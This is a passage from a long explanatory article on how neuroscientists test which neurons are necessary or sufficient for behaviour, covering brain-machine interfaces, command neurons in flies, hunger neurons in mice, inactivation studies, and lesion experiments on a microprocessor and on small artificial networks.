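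The animal also seems able to concentrate control in one neuron when it could use several. Abbasi, Lassagne and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback*, added up the firing of three neurons in each mouse's motor cortex (seven in two of the mice). The total set a virtual cursor to one of eight positions. The mouse received water if it licked while the cursor was in position 5. The mouse could not see the cursor, so the team signalled its position by shining light directly onto the whisker area of the cortex. In the most natural version, a bar of light moved across the cortex's map of the whiskers as the cursor moved.

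With the moving bar, the reward rate of ten mice rose from about 25 to 340 rewards per half-hour over five daily sessions. One of the three neurons came to fire much more, especially around the time of a reward, while the other two changed little. Abbasi and colleagues call this neuron dominant, but they define the dominant neuron as the one that fires most at the time of reward, so every group of three must have one. The growth of its firing with training is more informative, and it was clear only with the feedback that allowed the mice to learn.

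The dominant neuron sometimes changed between sessions. Of the six dominant neurons that Abbasi and colleagues could follow through all five sessions, four were dominant in only some. The researchers suggest that dominance takes a few days to emerge. If so, a "master" neuron has no special status in the brain beforehand, but becomes dominant through learning after the experimenter gives a few neurons control of the device.

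The same experiment shows that this depends on the rest of the brain. Eight mice without feedback did not improve, although the decoder could still turn their neurons' firing into rewards in the same way. Mice also failed to improve significantly when the light appeared in scrambled patterns. The time the cursor spent in the rewarded position increased only with the moving bar, so the other mice's failure wasn't just a matter of not knowing when to lick. Learning to drive a few neurons in the motor cortex therefore required suitable input from the touch area.

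### How many neurons does a useful interface need?

In 2002, Dawn Taylor and colleagues had monkeys control a cursor in three dimensions, and Mijail Serruya and colleagues had them control one in two. Both teams used small groups of neurons, roughly 8 to 30. Carmena and colleagues' 2003 experiment on reaching and grasping used much larger groups. Nicolelis and Lebedev drew partly on that work for their principles, which imply that reliable control needs a large population of neurons.

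This dispute arises partly because the two sides measure different things. Neuron-dropping curves usually come from ordinary arm movements, but during brain control the animal sees the cursor's errors and can correct them by changing how the neurons fire. Moritz and Fetz's 164 untuned cells would have been nearly useless for predicting which way a monkey pushed, yet the monkeys could move a cursor with them. A curve based on natural movement can therefore overestimate how many neurons an interface needs once its user has learned to control it.

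One advantage of larger groups, however, is speed. If a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second, half a second of recording contains about 10 spikes, and random variation typically changes that count by about three. Ten independent neurons firing at the same rate together produce 10 spikes in a twentieth of a second, so the decoder can respond ten times as fast with the same precision. Moritz and Fetz averaged over half a second, as did Arduin and colleagues, which is slow for catching a ball or steadying a cup.

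Using only a few neurons also limits how many things the user can control at once. One neuron's firing rate can set one quantity, such as a position along a line. Arduin and colleagues mention a person who used brain implants to control a robotic arm with seven degrees of freedom, meaning that it can move in seven independent ways. A decoder that sets all seven at once needs at least seven signals that the person can vary separately, and more if the signals are noisy.

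Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena showed in 2009 that a small set of neurons can work well if it stays the same. Researchers had often readjusted the decoder each day, so the monkey faced a slightly different task each time. Ganguly and Carmena instead recorded from the same motor cortex neurons day after day and kept the decoder fixed. As the monkeys became skilled, the neurons settled into a stable pattern of activity that reappeared promptly on later days. The monkeys could then learn a second decoder without losing the first.

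In that experiment, taking a few neurons out of the decoder disrupted control until the experimenters put them back. The device received only a small set of signals, and the monkey had learned to balance each against the others, so losing one left an error that nothing else in the decoder could correct. Georgopoulos's population vector, by contrast, hardly changed when he left out some of its hundreds of neurons, but this difference doesn't mean that the brain had switched from a distributed code to a local one.

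Interfaces for people now use many more channels. The speech interface that Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues described in 2025 records from 256 electrodes, and the implant in Neuralink's trials of 2025 and 2026 has 1,024. An electrode can pick up several cells or none, so these figures are not counts of neurons. They also don't show the minimum needed for useful control. Designers have reason to exceed that minimum, because some electrodes stop working over time and a person who wants to speak or type can't spend weeks learning to drive each neuron.

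### Four neurons, one for each direction

Liu and Schieber (2020), in *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, kept the decoder as small as they could while still allowing movement in two dimensions. They randomly chose four units from 10 to 20 candidates in a monkey's primary motor cortex and randomly assigned them to right, left, up and down, regardless of the units' preferred directions. Some units were single neurons, and others were mixtures of a few neurons that the electrode couldn't separate.

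Each unit's firing rate f, smoothed over about half a second and transformed to reduce its variability, produced a velocity in its assigned direction:

v = 6 × (f − f₂₀) / (f₈₀ − f₂₀) − 3

Here f₂₀ and f₈₀ are the rates that the unit stayed below 20% and 80% of the time. The velocity is −3 when the unit fires at f₂₀, zero halfway between the two rates and +3 at f₈₀, and the decoder kept it within those limits. The screen was 1,000 units wide, and the velocities are in screen units per hundredth of a second. The decoder then combined opposing units in what Liu and Schieber call a push-pull fashion:

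horizontal velocity = v_right − v_left

vertical velocity = v_up − v_down

In their example, v_right is 2.5, v_left is −0.3, v_up is −0.2 and v_down is −2.3. The horizontal velocity is 2.5 − (−0.3) = 2.8, and the vertical velocity is −0.2 − (−2.3) = 2.1. The cursor moves at √(2.8² + 2.1²) = 3.5 units, at an angle of 37 degrees above the horizontal. All of its upward motion comes from the "down" unit, which is firing slowly, while the "up" unit contributes a slight downward motion. A monkey can therefore move the cursor up by quieting one unit as well as by exciting another, and a unit that fell silent permanently would keep pushing the cursor in the direction opposite its label.

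Two monkeys learned to use this decoder, one with five sets of four units and the other with three. They first practised with only the up and down targets or only the left and right ones, which took five or six days on average. Progressing to all eight targets around the centre of the screen took another six to nine days. In the sessions that Liu and Schieber analysed, 7 to 17 days after training began on each set, the monkeys succeeded on more than 80% of trials.

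That success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because Liu and Schieber made the task easier with the interface to keep the monkeys from giving up. With a joystick, a monkey had four seconds to reach the target without touching a wrong one, and had to stay there for 0.6 seconds. With the interface, it had ten seconds, could pass through wrong targets and had to stay for only 0.05 seconds. A cursor moving at random would sometimes succeed under these rules. The cursor's average path led to the correct target, so the monkeys were controlling it, but individual paths were often convoluted. Paths were 55% longer than with the joystick in one monkey and 70% longer in the other.

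Of the 26 units that had a preferred direction in both tasks, 25 changed it significantly between the joystick and the interface, and on average the new direction was closer to the one the decoder had assigned. In five of the eight sets of four units, some preferred directions rotated clockwise and others anticlockwise. This makes it unlikely that the monkey was just aiming somewhere else, as a person might aim left of a target to allow for wind, because re-aiming would rotate all the preferred directions the same way.

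Many other neurons changed too. Liu and Schieber recorded from six areas, including the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, and parts of the parietal cortex that combine vision with the position of the arm. In most areas and most sets, at least a quarter of the recorded units had a preferred direction during control through the interface, although the decoder did not use any of them. Among the units with a preferred direction in both tasks, that direction differed significantly between the tasks for 72% in one monkey and 74% in the other.

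Liu and Schieber also used Granger causality to look for signs of communication between the four controlling units and other units. This method tests whether one unit's past spikes help to predict another's next spikes. The share of other units with such a link to at least one of the four rose from 21% with the joystick to 36% with the interface in the first monkey, and from 27% to 35% in the second. Despite the method's name, such a link is statistical and doesn't show that one unit affects the other.

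Some of this widespread activity might therefore be irrelevant to control. Watching a cursor, expecting a reward and deciding when to begin could all activate these areas without helping the four units fire correctly. But Liu and Schieber have a good argument that at least some other neurons must be involved. The four units are in the motor cortex and can't detect the target, so information about its location has to reach them through other cells. We can't tell from this argument which cells those are, and Liu and Schieber acknowledge that they may not have recorded them.

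### Patterns that are hard to produce

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) found that some decoders are much harder to learn than others, depending on how neurons normally fire together. This suggests that the brain can't set every neuron's firing independently. If it could, it could learn any decoder, given time to discover which neurons the decoder used.

The researchers recorded 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex of two monkeys. Each pattern of activity in these units can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The points don't fill the space, because the activity of many units rises and falls together. Each day the researchers used a statistical method to find ten dimensions that captured most of this shared variation. They call this smaller space the *intrinsic manifold*, and it represents the patterns of joint activity that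 the population usually produces.

For a simpler example, take four neurons, A1, A2, B1 and B2. The two A neurons always fire together, and so do the two B neurons, so the population can vary in only two ways. Suppose a decoder moves the cursor right according to A1 + A2 and up according to B1 + B2. The experimenter can change it in two ways:

| Decoder | Right | Up | What the usual patterns can do |
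|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A1 + A2 | B1 + B2 | Move the cursor right and up independently |
| Within the manifold | B1 + B2 | A1 + A2 | Move it independently, once the monkey learns the swap |
| Outside the manifold | A1 + B1 | A2 + B2 | Move it only along a diagonal |

In the last row, both sums are always equal because A1 matches A2 and B1 matches B2. To move the cursor straight to the right, the monkey must make A1 fire without A2, or B1 without B2, which it has never needed to do before.

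Sadtler and colleagues started each session with a decoder that the monkey could use well, then switched to a new one of either type. Performance fell at first with both. Within a session, the monkeys largely recovered when the new decoder used the population's usual patterns, but improved much less when it required new ones. After a change within the manifold, they also showed a brief after-effect when the team restored the original decoder, as people do when they take off distorting glasses, a sign that they had adapted to the new decoder. Changes outside the manifold produced no such after-effect.

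The two types of decoder were equally hard to use at first and required individual units to change their preferred directions by similar amounts, so the monkeys probably did not fail simply because the outside-manifold decoders were a bigger change. Sadtler and colleagues conclude that patterns of joint activity may be better candidates than individual neurons for the basic units of voluntary control.

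The limit that Sadtler and colleagues found applies to a few hours of practice. They suggested that practice over several days might overcome it, and in later experiments with longer training, monkeys gradually learned to produce new patterns. Liu and Schieber think their randomly assigned decoder usually required such patterns, which would explain why their monkeys needed about two weeks. They inferred this from the slow learning and the changes in the four units, since they didn't measure the intrinsic manifold.

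### One neuron or a pattern that includes it?

Sadtler's result seems hard to reconcile with Moritz and Fetz's. If neurons are constrained to fire together in patterns, a monkey shouldn't be able to learn to control almost any single neuron within half an hour.

The four-neuron example resolves most of the conflict. Suppose the decoder uses only A1. The monkey can then move the cursor by producing the usual A pattern, in which A2 fires as well. A researcher who recorded only A1 would see a monkey controlling one neuron. The monkey can drive any neuron that takes part in a pattern it can already produce, without separating that neuron from its partners. The task becomes difficult when a decoder rewards the monkey for changing partners' firing rates in different directions, as Sadtler's outside-manifold decoders did and as Liu and Schieber's may have done.

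The evidence suggests that the brain does somewhat more than this minimum. Arduin's rewarded neurons fired earlier than their neighbours and controlled the bottle better than the neighbours would have. One of Abbasi's three neurons increased its firing while the others barely changed, even though the decoder gave all three equal weight. Learning can therefore favour one neuron over others nearby. It does so only as a matter of degree, because the neighbours in Arduin's experiments changed too, and the electrodes recorded only a tiny fraction of the cells that might have changed.

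The brain may also involve fewer neurons as control becomes easier. Liu and Schieber describe an experiment in which people learned to control the activity recorded by one electrode on the surface of the brain. At first, activity also increased in their prefrontal, premotor and parietal cortex, but it declined as they learned. Liu and Schieber accept that their own monkeys were still at a fairly early stage of learning, and that longer training might have reduced activity in units outside the decoder. Some of the widespread activity may therefore reflect the effort of finding out what works.

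To find out which brain activity a trained monkey needs to control the cursor, an experimenter could silence its premotor cortex while leaving the four motor cortex units connected to the cursor. If the monkey lost control, those four units would still be sufficient to move the cursor, but the monkey would have needed its premotor cortex to make them fire at the right time.

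## Does an action fail when the neurons that can trigger it are silenced?

In the 1960s, Kazuo Ikeda took apart a crayfish's nerve cord in Cornelis Wiersma's laboratory at Caltech and stimulated its neurons one at a time. A few could start or stop the rhythm that drives the swimmerets, the small paddles under the animal's abdomen. Ikeda called these cells command neurons, as *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity* recounts. If the name is accurate, a single cell, the smallest possible set, can determine whether a whole action happens.

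In 1978, Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss set out three criteria for calling a cell the "command neuron" for a behaviour. The neuron must normally be active when the animal performs the behaviour. Making it fire in that normal pattern must produce the complete behaviour. And once the neuron is removed, the usual stimulus must no longer produce the behaviour. The first criterion matters more now than it did then, because a laser can make a neuron fire in ways it never does naturally.

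Very few neurons are both necessary and sufficient in this strict sense, according to *The functional organization of descending sensory-motor pathways in Drosophila*. Even the fruit fly's giant fibres don't meet this standard. Activating them makes the fly jump into the air, as it does when something looms over it, but the fly needs them only for its fastest kind of take-off. *Reticulospinal Systems for Tuning Motor Commands*, by contrast, describes command neurons as widespread and suggests that the prototype is the Mauthner cell, a brainstem neuron in fish. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how strictly to apply the test of necessity.

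In larger nervous systems, the set of neurons that can trigger an action is often not the set that the action requires. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* describes a group of visual neurons in young zebrafish. Stimulating just one of them could make a fish start hunting when there was no prey, and killing the cells impaired natural hunting. The paper calls the group a "command system" because neurons that can replace one another are unlikely to be individually necessary.

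Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An intralayer microcircuit in the temporal association cortex underlies sensory-induced escape*, call a whole population of cells in the mouse cortex "motor command neurons". When they silenced these cells, mice stopped running away from sounds, lights and puffs of air. But the same pathway also contributes to spontaneous running, so the mice may have lost some of their ability to run as well as the command to escape.

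Weiss later worked on CBI-2, a sea slug neuron that fits the original idea only loosely. Evans, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *The Complement of Projection Neurons Activated*, report that CBI-2 can trigger the motor pattern for swallowing food, but only after repeated stimulation. The first few patterns are poorly formed. They add that animals often activate several neurons of this kind to begin a behaviour.

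### Command neurons in headless flies

A fruit fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Activating only two or four of them can make the fly walk or groom, yet many more are active when it walks or grooms naturally. Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024), in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, tested whether those few neurons work by recruiting other descending neurons.

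Researchers aimed a laser at the fly's neck to stimulate one set of command-like neurons for five seconds at a time, while recording calcium signals from the fibres of other descending neurons that pass through the neck. All three sets tested activated additional descending neurons. These were largely the same neurons that were active during the natural behaviour, although stimulating the pair that triggers forward walking also activated a small group that is inactive when a fly walks spontaneously.

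To test whether the recruited neurons matter, the team cut off the flies' heads and sealed the necks. A headless fly can live and move for hours. The laser can still activate the command-like neurons' fibres in the nerve cord, but these neurons can no longer recruit others because their connections to them were in the head.

| Neurons driven | Intact fly | Other descending neurons contacted directly | Headless fly |
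|---|---|---:|---|
| DNp09 (2 cells) | Walks forwards | 32 | Contracts its abdomen |
| aDN2 (2 cells) | Grooms its antennae | 23 | Moves its front legs towards its neck |
| MDN (4 cells) | Walks backwards | 14 | Walks backwards |

The contact counts come from a connectome, a map of the connections between all the neurons in a fly's brain. The result for MDN shows that losing the head does not in itself stop a fly from walking. *Distributed control of motor circuits for backward walking in Drosophila* (Feng, Sen and colleagues, 2020) had already used MDN as its example of a command-type neuron, and MDN seems to fit that description better than the other two. However, each comparison used only five flies, so MDN's effect could have weakened somewhat without the test detecting it.

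Decapitation is a crude way to prevent recruitment because it also removes the rest of the brain. Braun and colleagues tried silencing the recruited neurons with light, but this would have reached only some of them, and it made the flies groom. They then used the connectome to predict the effects of activating nine more sets of neurons. Activating DNb02, which contacts 20 other descending neurons, makes an intact fly turn but only makes a headless fly flex its front legs. Activating DNg14, which contacts no other descending neurons, makes the abdomen dip and vibrate with or without a head. The other seven sets also followed the pattern.

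Successful predictions are better evidence than the original three cases, but they don't rule out another explanation. The well-connected neurons tend to drive more complex actions, such as walking and turning, and these actions may depend on the brain for reasons unrelated to other descending neurons.

The experiment doesn't show that a fly needs DNp09 to walk. Braun and colleagues describe command-like neurons as sufficient but not necessary, and at least two other types, BDN2 and oDN1, also drive walking. The neurons that can trigger forward walking may therefore be dispensable, but the walking they trigger fails without the other neurons they recruit.

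### Hunger neurons in adults and newborns

AgRP neurons are a small population in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, that becomes more active the longer a mouse goes without food. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte and colleagues (2011) activated these neurons with light. Activating only 800 made well-fed mice eat voraciously within minutes, and stimulating more cells, or stimulating them at a higher rate, had a larger effect. The mice had never experienced the stimulation before, so they can't have learned to treat it as a cue, as animals may have done in many of the experiments on small groups of cortical neurons. They also ate rather than drank, which makes a general increase in activity an unlikely explanation.

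Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005) tested whether adult mice need AgRP neurons to feed by killing those neurons (*NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*). They bred mice whose AgRP neurons carried the human receptor for diphtheria toxin, then injected the toxin at a dose that ordinary mice usually tolerate.

Within a week of one injection, adult mice were eating less than 20% of their normal amount. They lost about a fifth of their body weight, and the team had to put them down. The mice drank more water than before, so they could still reach the feeding tubes and lick. Feeding them by hand through a tube kept them alive.

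Mice that received the toxin as newborns also lost about 85% of the cells, yet they grew up only about 11% lighter than their littermates and ate just as much. If a few surviving AgRP neurons had kept them eating, a second dose in adulthood should have starved them. But five of seven mice survived a second dose injected into the brain, and five of eight survived one injected into muscle, so most could apparently eat without these neurons. The five that died may have depended on neurons that survived the first dose. Luquet and colleagues conclude that a newborn's feeding circuits can reorganise to compensate for the loss, but an adult's cannot readily do so.

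AgRP neurons also meet Kupfermann and Weiss's first criterion poorly. When a hungry mouse sees or smells food, these neurons quieten within seconds, often before the first bite, and stay quiet for the rest of the meal. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes the continued eating to a chemical signal that outlasts the neurons' firing. If so, AgRP neurons prepare the mouse to eat, and other neurons must control the eating itself.

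The finding that adult mice starve after losing their AgRP neurons became a textbook result, and *Starvation after AgRP neuron ablation is independent of melanocortin signaling* (2008) later reported it again. But Fadelli (2023) reports in *AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus may not be essential* that two laboratories, one in Texas and one in China, have since failed to reproduce it. The Texas group killed the neurons with low doses of diphtheria toxin, and the Chinese group switched on a gene that makes cells self-destruct. In both cases, adult mice with free access to food ate normally and kept their weight. High doses of the toxin made even ordinary mice eat less and sometimes killed them. Cheng Zhan, who led the work in China, suggests that general toxicity may explain the earlier starvation.

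Toxicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Luquet's control mice received the same doses of toxin by injection into muscle and survived without losing weight. When the team put the toxin directly into the brain, every mouse with the receptor stopped eating, but the controls did not. These controls can't rule out harm from the dying cells themselves, perhaps through disturbance of their neighbours. Any such harm might depend on how the cells die. The disagreement is unresolved. *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant is abolished*, published in March 2026, still treats it as established that adult mice die without AgRP neurons.

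The mice in the 2023 experiments were not entirely normal, because they ate less than usual when food returned after a fast. *Ablation of AgRP neurons impairs adaption to restricted feeding* (Tan, Knight and Friedman, 2014) reported a similar weakness in mice that had lost about half of these neurons as newborns. These mice ate and weighed the same as others when food was always available, but about 30% died when their feeding times were restricted. Experiments with constant access to food are therefore a poor test of whether an animal needs its hunger neurons.

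### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

Sometimes two brain areas can each produce the same action. Stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes a monkey's eyes jump to a new position. According to *Methods matter*, permanently destroying one area impairs these eye movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting deficit. An experimenter who destroyed only the frontal eye field and waited a few months before testing might wrongly conclude that it plays no part in moving the eyes.

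Temporary silencing avoids the long wait, but it can produce the opposite error. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods in rats that had learned a precise sequence of movements and in zebra finches that had learned a song. Suddenly inactivating the motor cortex in the rats, or a nucleus called Nif in the finches, badly disrupted the skill, but animals with permanent lesions of the same areas recovered it spontaneously.

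Otchy and colleagues traced the problem in the finches to HVC, an area that helps to control song and receives input from Nif. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity. Within days after Nif was permanently lesioned, both HVC's activity and the song had recovered. Otchy and colleagues suggest that neurons in HVC adjusted to the loss of input.

For example, suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 10. Area A sends it a constant input of 4, while area B sends 8 when the neuron should fire and 0 when it should not. The total alternates between 12 and 4, so the neuron fires at the right times, and all the information about timing comes from B. If an experimenter silences A, the total never exceeds 8 and the neuron stops firing. If the neuron's threshold then falls to 6 over several days, it again fires at the right times without A.

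In this example, A is necessary for the skill on the first day in the same way that the hallway's supply cable is necessary, because the neuron needs A's input to function at all. An experimenter who saw the skill collapse might easily conclude that A specifies the movement. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who was not involved in the work, told The Scientist, in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, that one could have suspected such effects at a distance, but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

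Some of the earliest songs after the permanent lesions in Otchy's experiment were severely degraded, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *This week in neuroblunders*, a pseudonymous blog post (Neurocritic, 2015). So the two methods gave similar results at first and diverged as the birds recovered.

Recovery of a behaviour also doesn't show that the silenced neurons were unimportant beforehand. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became highly similar to the originals, even though some of HVC's activity remained abnormal. The birds had apparently found a different way to produce nearly the same song.

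The result also depends on how much tissue is silenced. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that a drug or lesion that spreads beyond its target can exaggerate the target's role, while one that spares part of the target can hide that role, because the remaining tissue may be enough for the task.

### Activity that predicts a decision

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, was for years a leading candidate for where monkeys make decisions about what they see. When a monkey judges the direction of moving dots and answers with an eye movement, many LIP neurons change their firing gradually, as if they were adding up the evidence. Their activity also varies with the monkey's choice. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and from MT, the motion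 area that Salzman, Britten and Newsome had stimulated, and then inactivated each area in turn.

Fluctuations in LIP's activity predicted the monkeys' choices strongly, and those in MT only weakly. But inactivating MT made the monkeys much worse at judging the motion, while inactivating LIP had no measurable effect on their performance. The drug had reached LIP, because it changed where the monkeys looked in a separate free-choice task.

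*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022) complicates this conclusion. Four monkeys judged either the direction of moving dots or which of two targets had appeared first, while researchers inactivated LIP on one side of the brain. This biased the monkeys' decisions, but the bias faded within a session while the neurons were still silent, and weakened over successive sessions, apparently because other areas compensated. Averaging over a whole session could therefore hide a real but brief effect. The silenced part of LIP may normally contribute to the monkeys' decisions, even though they could still decide without it.

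A correlation with choice can also come from signals that an area receives but does not pass on. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, used inactivation to look for such signals. They recorded from MT while two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and from V4, an area that responds to form, while two others identified shapes. In each of 14 sessions, they recorded before and after injecting muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing.

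They measured the local field potential, the slowly changing voltage around an electrode. It persists when the local neurons fall silent because it partly reflects signals arriving from other areas. The team divided it into frequency bands and calculated each band's choice probability. This is the chance that the band's power is higher on a trial where the monkey chooses the stimulus the recorded neurons prefer than on a trial where it chooses the alternative. A value of 0.5 means that power and choice are unrelated.

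| Frequency band | Choice probability before muscimol | After muscimol |
|---|---:|---:|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The monkeys performed worse after the injections, so MT and V4 contribute to these judgements. But the low-gamma signal still predicted choices almost as well when the drug had silenced the local neurons. Silent neurons can't influence a choice, so this signal probably came from elsewhere. Without silencing the neurons, a researcher could easily have mistaken it for the area's own contribution.

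The high-gamma result is harder to interpret. High-gamma power closely follows local firing, so its link with choice would probably have disappeared when the neurons fell silent, whether or not they had been influencing the choice. Hou and colleagues treat the loss of this link as consistent with a causal role. They also found that a decoder could still identify the stimulus from high-gamma activity, which suggests that the drug had not simply erased the signal. The evidence for this is stronger in V4, where decoding accuracy went from 62.6% to 61.6%, than in MT, where it fell from 56.6% to 51.9%, close to guessing.

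### What a careful claim would say

The review *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* claims in a section heading that these neurons are "necessary and sufficient" to start the full feeding sequence. In formal logic, this would mean that a mouse starts to eat whenever its AgRP neurons are active, and only then. But these neurons can be active for hours in a mouse that has no food, and mice that lost most of them at birth still eat. Mismatches like this led Yoshihara and Yoshihara to object to biologists' use of the phrase.

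Anderson and Sternberg defend the phrase as shorthand for two kinds of experiment, which answers the logical objection. But the shorthand can still mislead readers into thinking that the same cells passed both tests under the same conditions. Aponte's group briefly activated as few as 800 AgRP neurons in healthy mice, whereas Luquet's group permanently killed more than 80% of the AgRP population. In zebrafish, activating a single cell could start a hunt, but the evidence that the fish need these cells to hunt comes from destroying a group of them.

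Alex Gomez-Marin argues more broadly in *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* (2017) that even when both tests succeed, they show only that the behaviour depends on the circuit and do not explain the behaviour. The fly experiments support him. Researchers knew that driving DNp09 made flies walk forwards before they knew that it did so by recruiting other neurons, and they could not have predicted from the first fact alone what a headless fly would do.

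A more careful claim would include the number of cells, the state of the animal, and how quickly and for how long the experimenters changed the cells' activity. For example, activating about 800 AgRP neurons makes well-fed mice eat within minutes. Mice that lose most of these neurons at birth eat almost normally when food is plentiful, and laboratories disagree about whether adult mice starve when they suddenly lose them.

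## Do lesions and stimulation give true answers when the whole system is known?

Laboratories disagree about whether adult mice need their AgRP neurons to eat, and there is no known answer to check their results against. Lesions, stimulation and recording are easier to check on a system whose every part researchers can read and change. They can use these methods on it as neuroscientists would, then compare their conclusions with how the system works.

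In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early Atari games. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

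### Transistors that stop only one game

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---:|
| None | about 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

By the usual logic of lesion experiments, some of the 186 transistors would be "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because transistors form small circuits that do simple jobs such as adding two digits. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts before drawing its first picture. A fault in the subtraction circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong, although any other game that subtracts would need the circuit too.

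The lesion results are correct, since the game does fail. The error is to infer a transistor's function from the one behaviour that fails without it. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the lesions if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing.

They also forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on, although they describe the transistors as removed. This is more like making a neuron fire constantly than killing it. Some games may have failed because a transistor was stuck on, even if they could have run without that transistor. So the experiment does not cleanly test whether each transistor was necessary, even though the system allows perfect control.

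Recording from the chip was no more reliable. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording illustrate have no direct role in setting it. They also tried Granger causality, the method that Liu and Schieber applied to monkeys using a brain-machine interface. It correctly showed that the chip's registers (small working stores) affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But during the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

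In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have far more redundancy than a chip, which is true but makes single lesions harder to interpret. His stronger objection is that a chip's games are programs running on general-purpose hardware, so no transistor could belong to one game, whereas learning changes the brain's own connections, so a neuron could come to serve one behaviour. The chip therefore shows that a lesion can have a selective effect without any specialisation, but it doesn't rule out specialised neurons.

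*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that a trained network is a fairer test. Like a brain, it learns by adjusting many connections, and its units add up weighted inputs. Its designers don't know in advance how it solves the task. Lindsay sees this as an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may steer their analysis towards it.

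### When one unit covers for another

Suppose either of two units, A and B, can sustain a behaviour alone. An experimenter who lesioned each unit separately would conclude that neither matters. They would have to remove both to discover that the behaviour depends on them.

Units can also counteract each other. Suppose unit C tends to stop the behaviour and unit D suppresses C. Removing D stops the behaviour, but removing C as well restores it.

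| Units left in place | Backup pair | | Units left in place | Trigger and brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Works | | C and D | Works |
| A only | Works | | C only | Fails |
| B only | Works | | D only | Works |
| Neither | Fails | | Neither | Works |

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found both kinds of interaction in a network of only 19 units and 51 connections. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the network to play Space Invaders. It played poorly, but well enough for a lesion to affect its performance. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person.

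Fakhar and Hilgetag removed the units one at a time and found that removing unit 0 made little difference. They also cut the connections one at a time, and the most damaging cut was to a loop from unit 0 back to itself. These results seem contradictory, because removing unit 0 also removes its loop.

Unit 0 is the output for "do nothing". One of the network's inputs (C in the table) excites it, and the loop (D) inhibits it. Without the loop, unit 0 becomes so active that the player freezes and gets shot. Removing unit 0 is harmless because the network can then no longer output "do nothing". Cutting both the loop and the input also restores normal play.

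Something similar happens in real brains. In the Sprague effect, first described in cats, a second brain lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that an earlier lesion disrupted. Fakhar and Hilgetag show that a simple arrangement of inhibition can produce such an effect without relearning, since their network's connections were fixed. They studied only one small network, so we can't tell from their result how common this arrangement is in brains.

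*Lost in translation* argues that when many factors act jointly, each is typically an "INUS condition", an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Cutting the loop fits this description because it freezes the player only if the exciting input is intact. Together, the cut and the input are enough to ruin the game, but other faults could ruin it too.

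To include such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated each unit's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's result fairly among its members. If the system is rebuilt one unit at a time, a unit's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that unit is added, taken over all possible orders. If the behaviour scores 100 when it works and 0 when it fails, whichever of A and B is added first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 50. D also averages 50, because it adds 100 if C is already there and nothing otherwise. C averages −50.

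The calculation detects backup units that single lesions miss, but it quickly becomes impractical. The 19 units allow 524,288 combinations of lesions, and the 51 connections allow more than two quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore tested all single lesions but only a sample of about 70,000 combinations.

A Shapley value also measures something different from a lesion. Unit 0 had the highest value, although removing it alone didn't change how well the network played. The value averages a unit's effect over many badly damaged networks, in which unit 0 may matter more. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that it doesn't show how a unit contributes either. They found out why the player froze by examining the activity of the units involved.

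### Neurons that barely encode the choice

Stimulation experiments can go wrong if researchers choose their targets by what the neurons encode. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues, 2025, preprint) tested this in networks fitted to recordings from mice. The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, then licked to the left or right. The recordings covered 7,884 neurons in a part of the motor cortex that maintains the planned choice. The team trained one network for each side of the brain, with one unit per recorded neuron, to reproduce the average activity.

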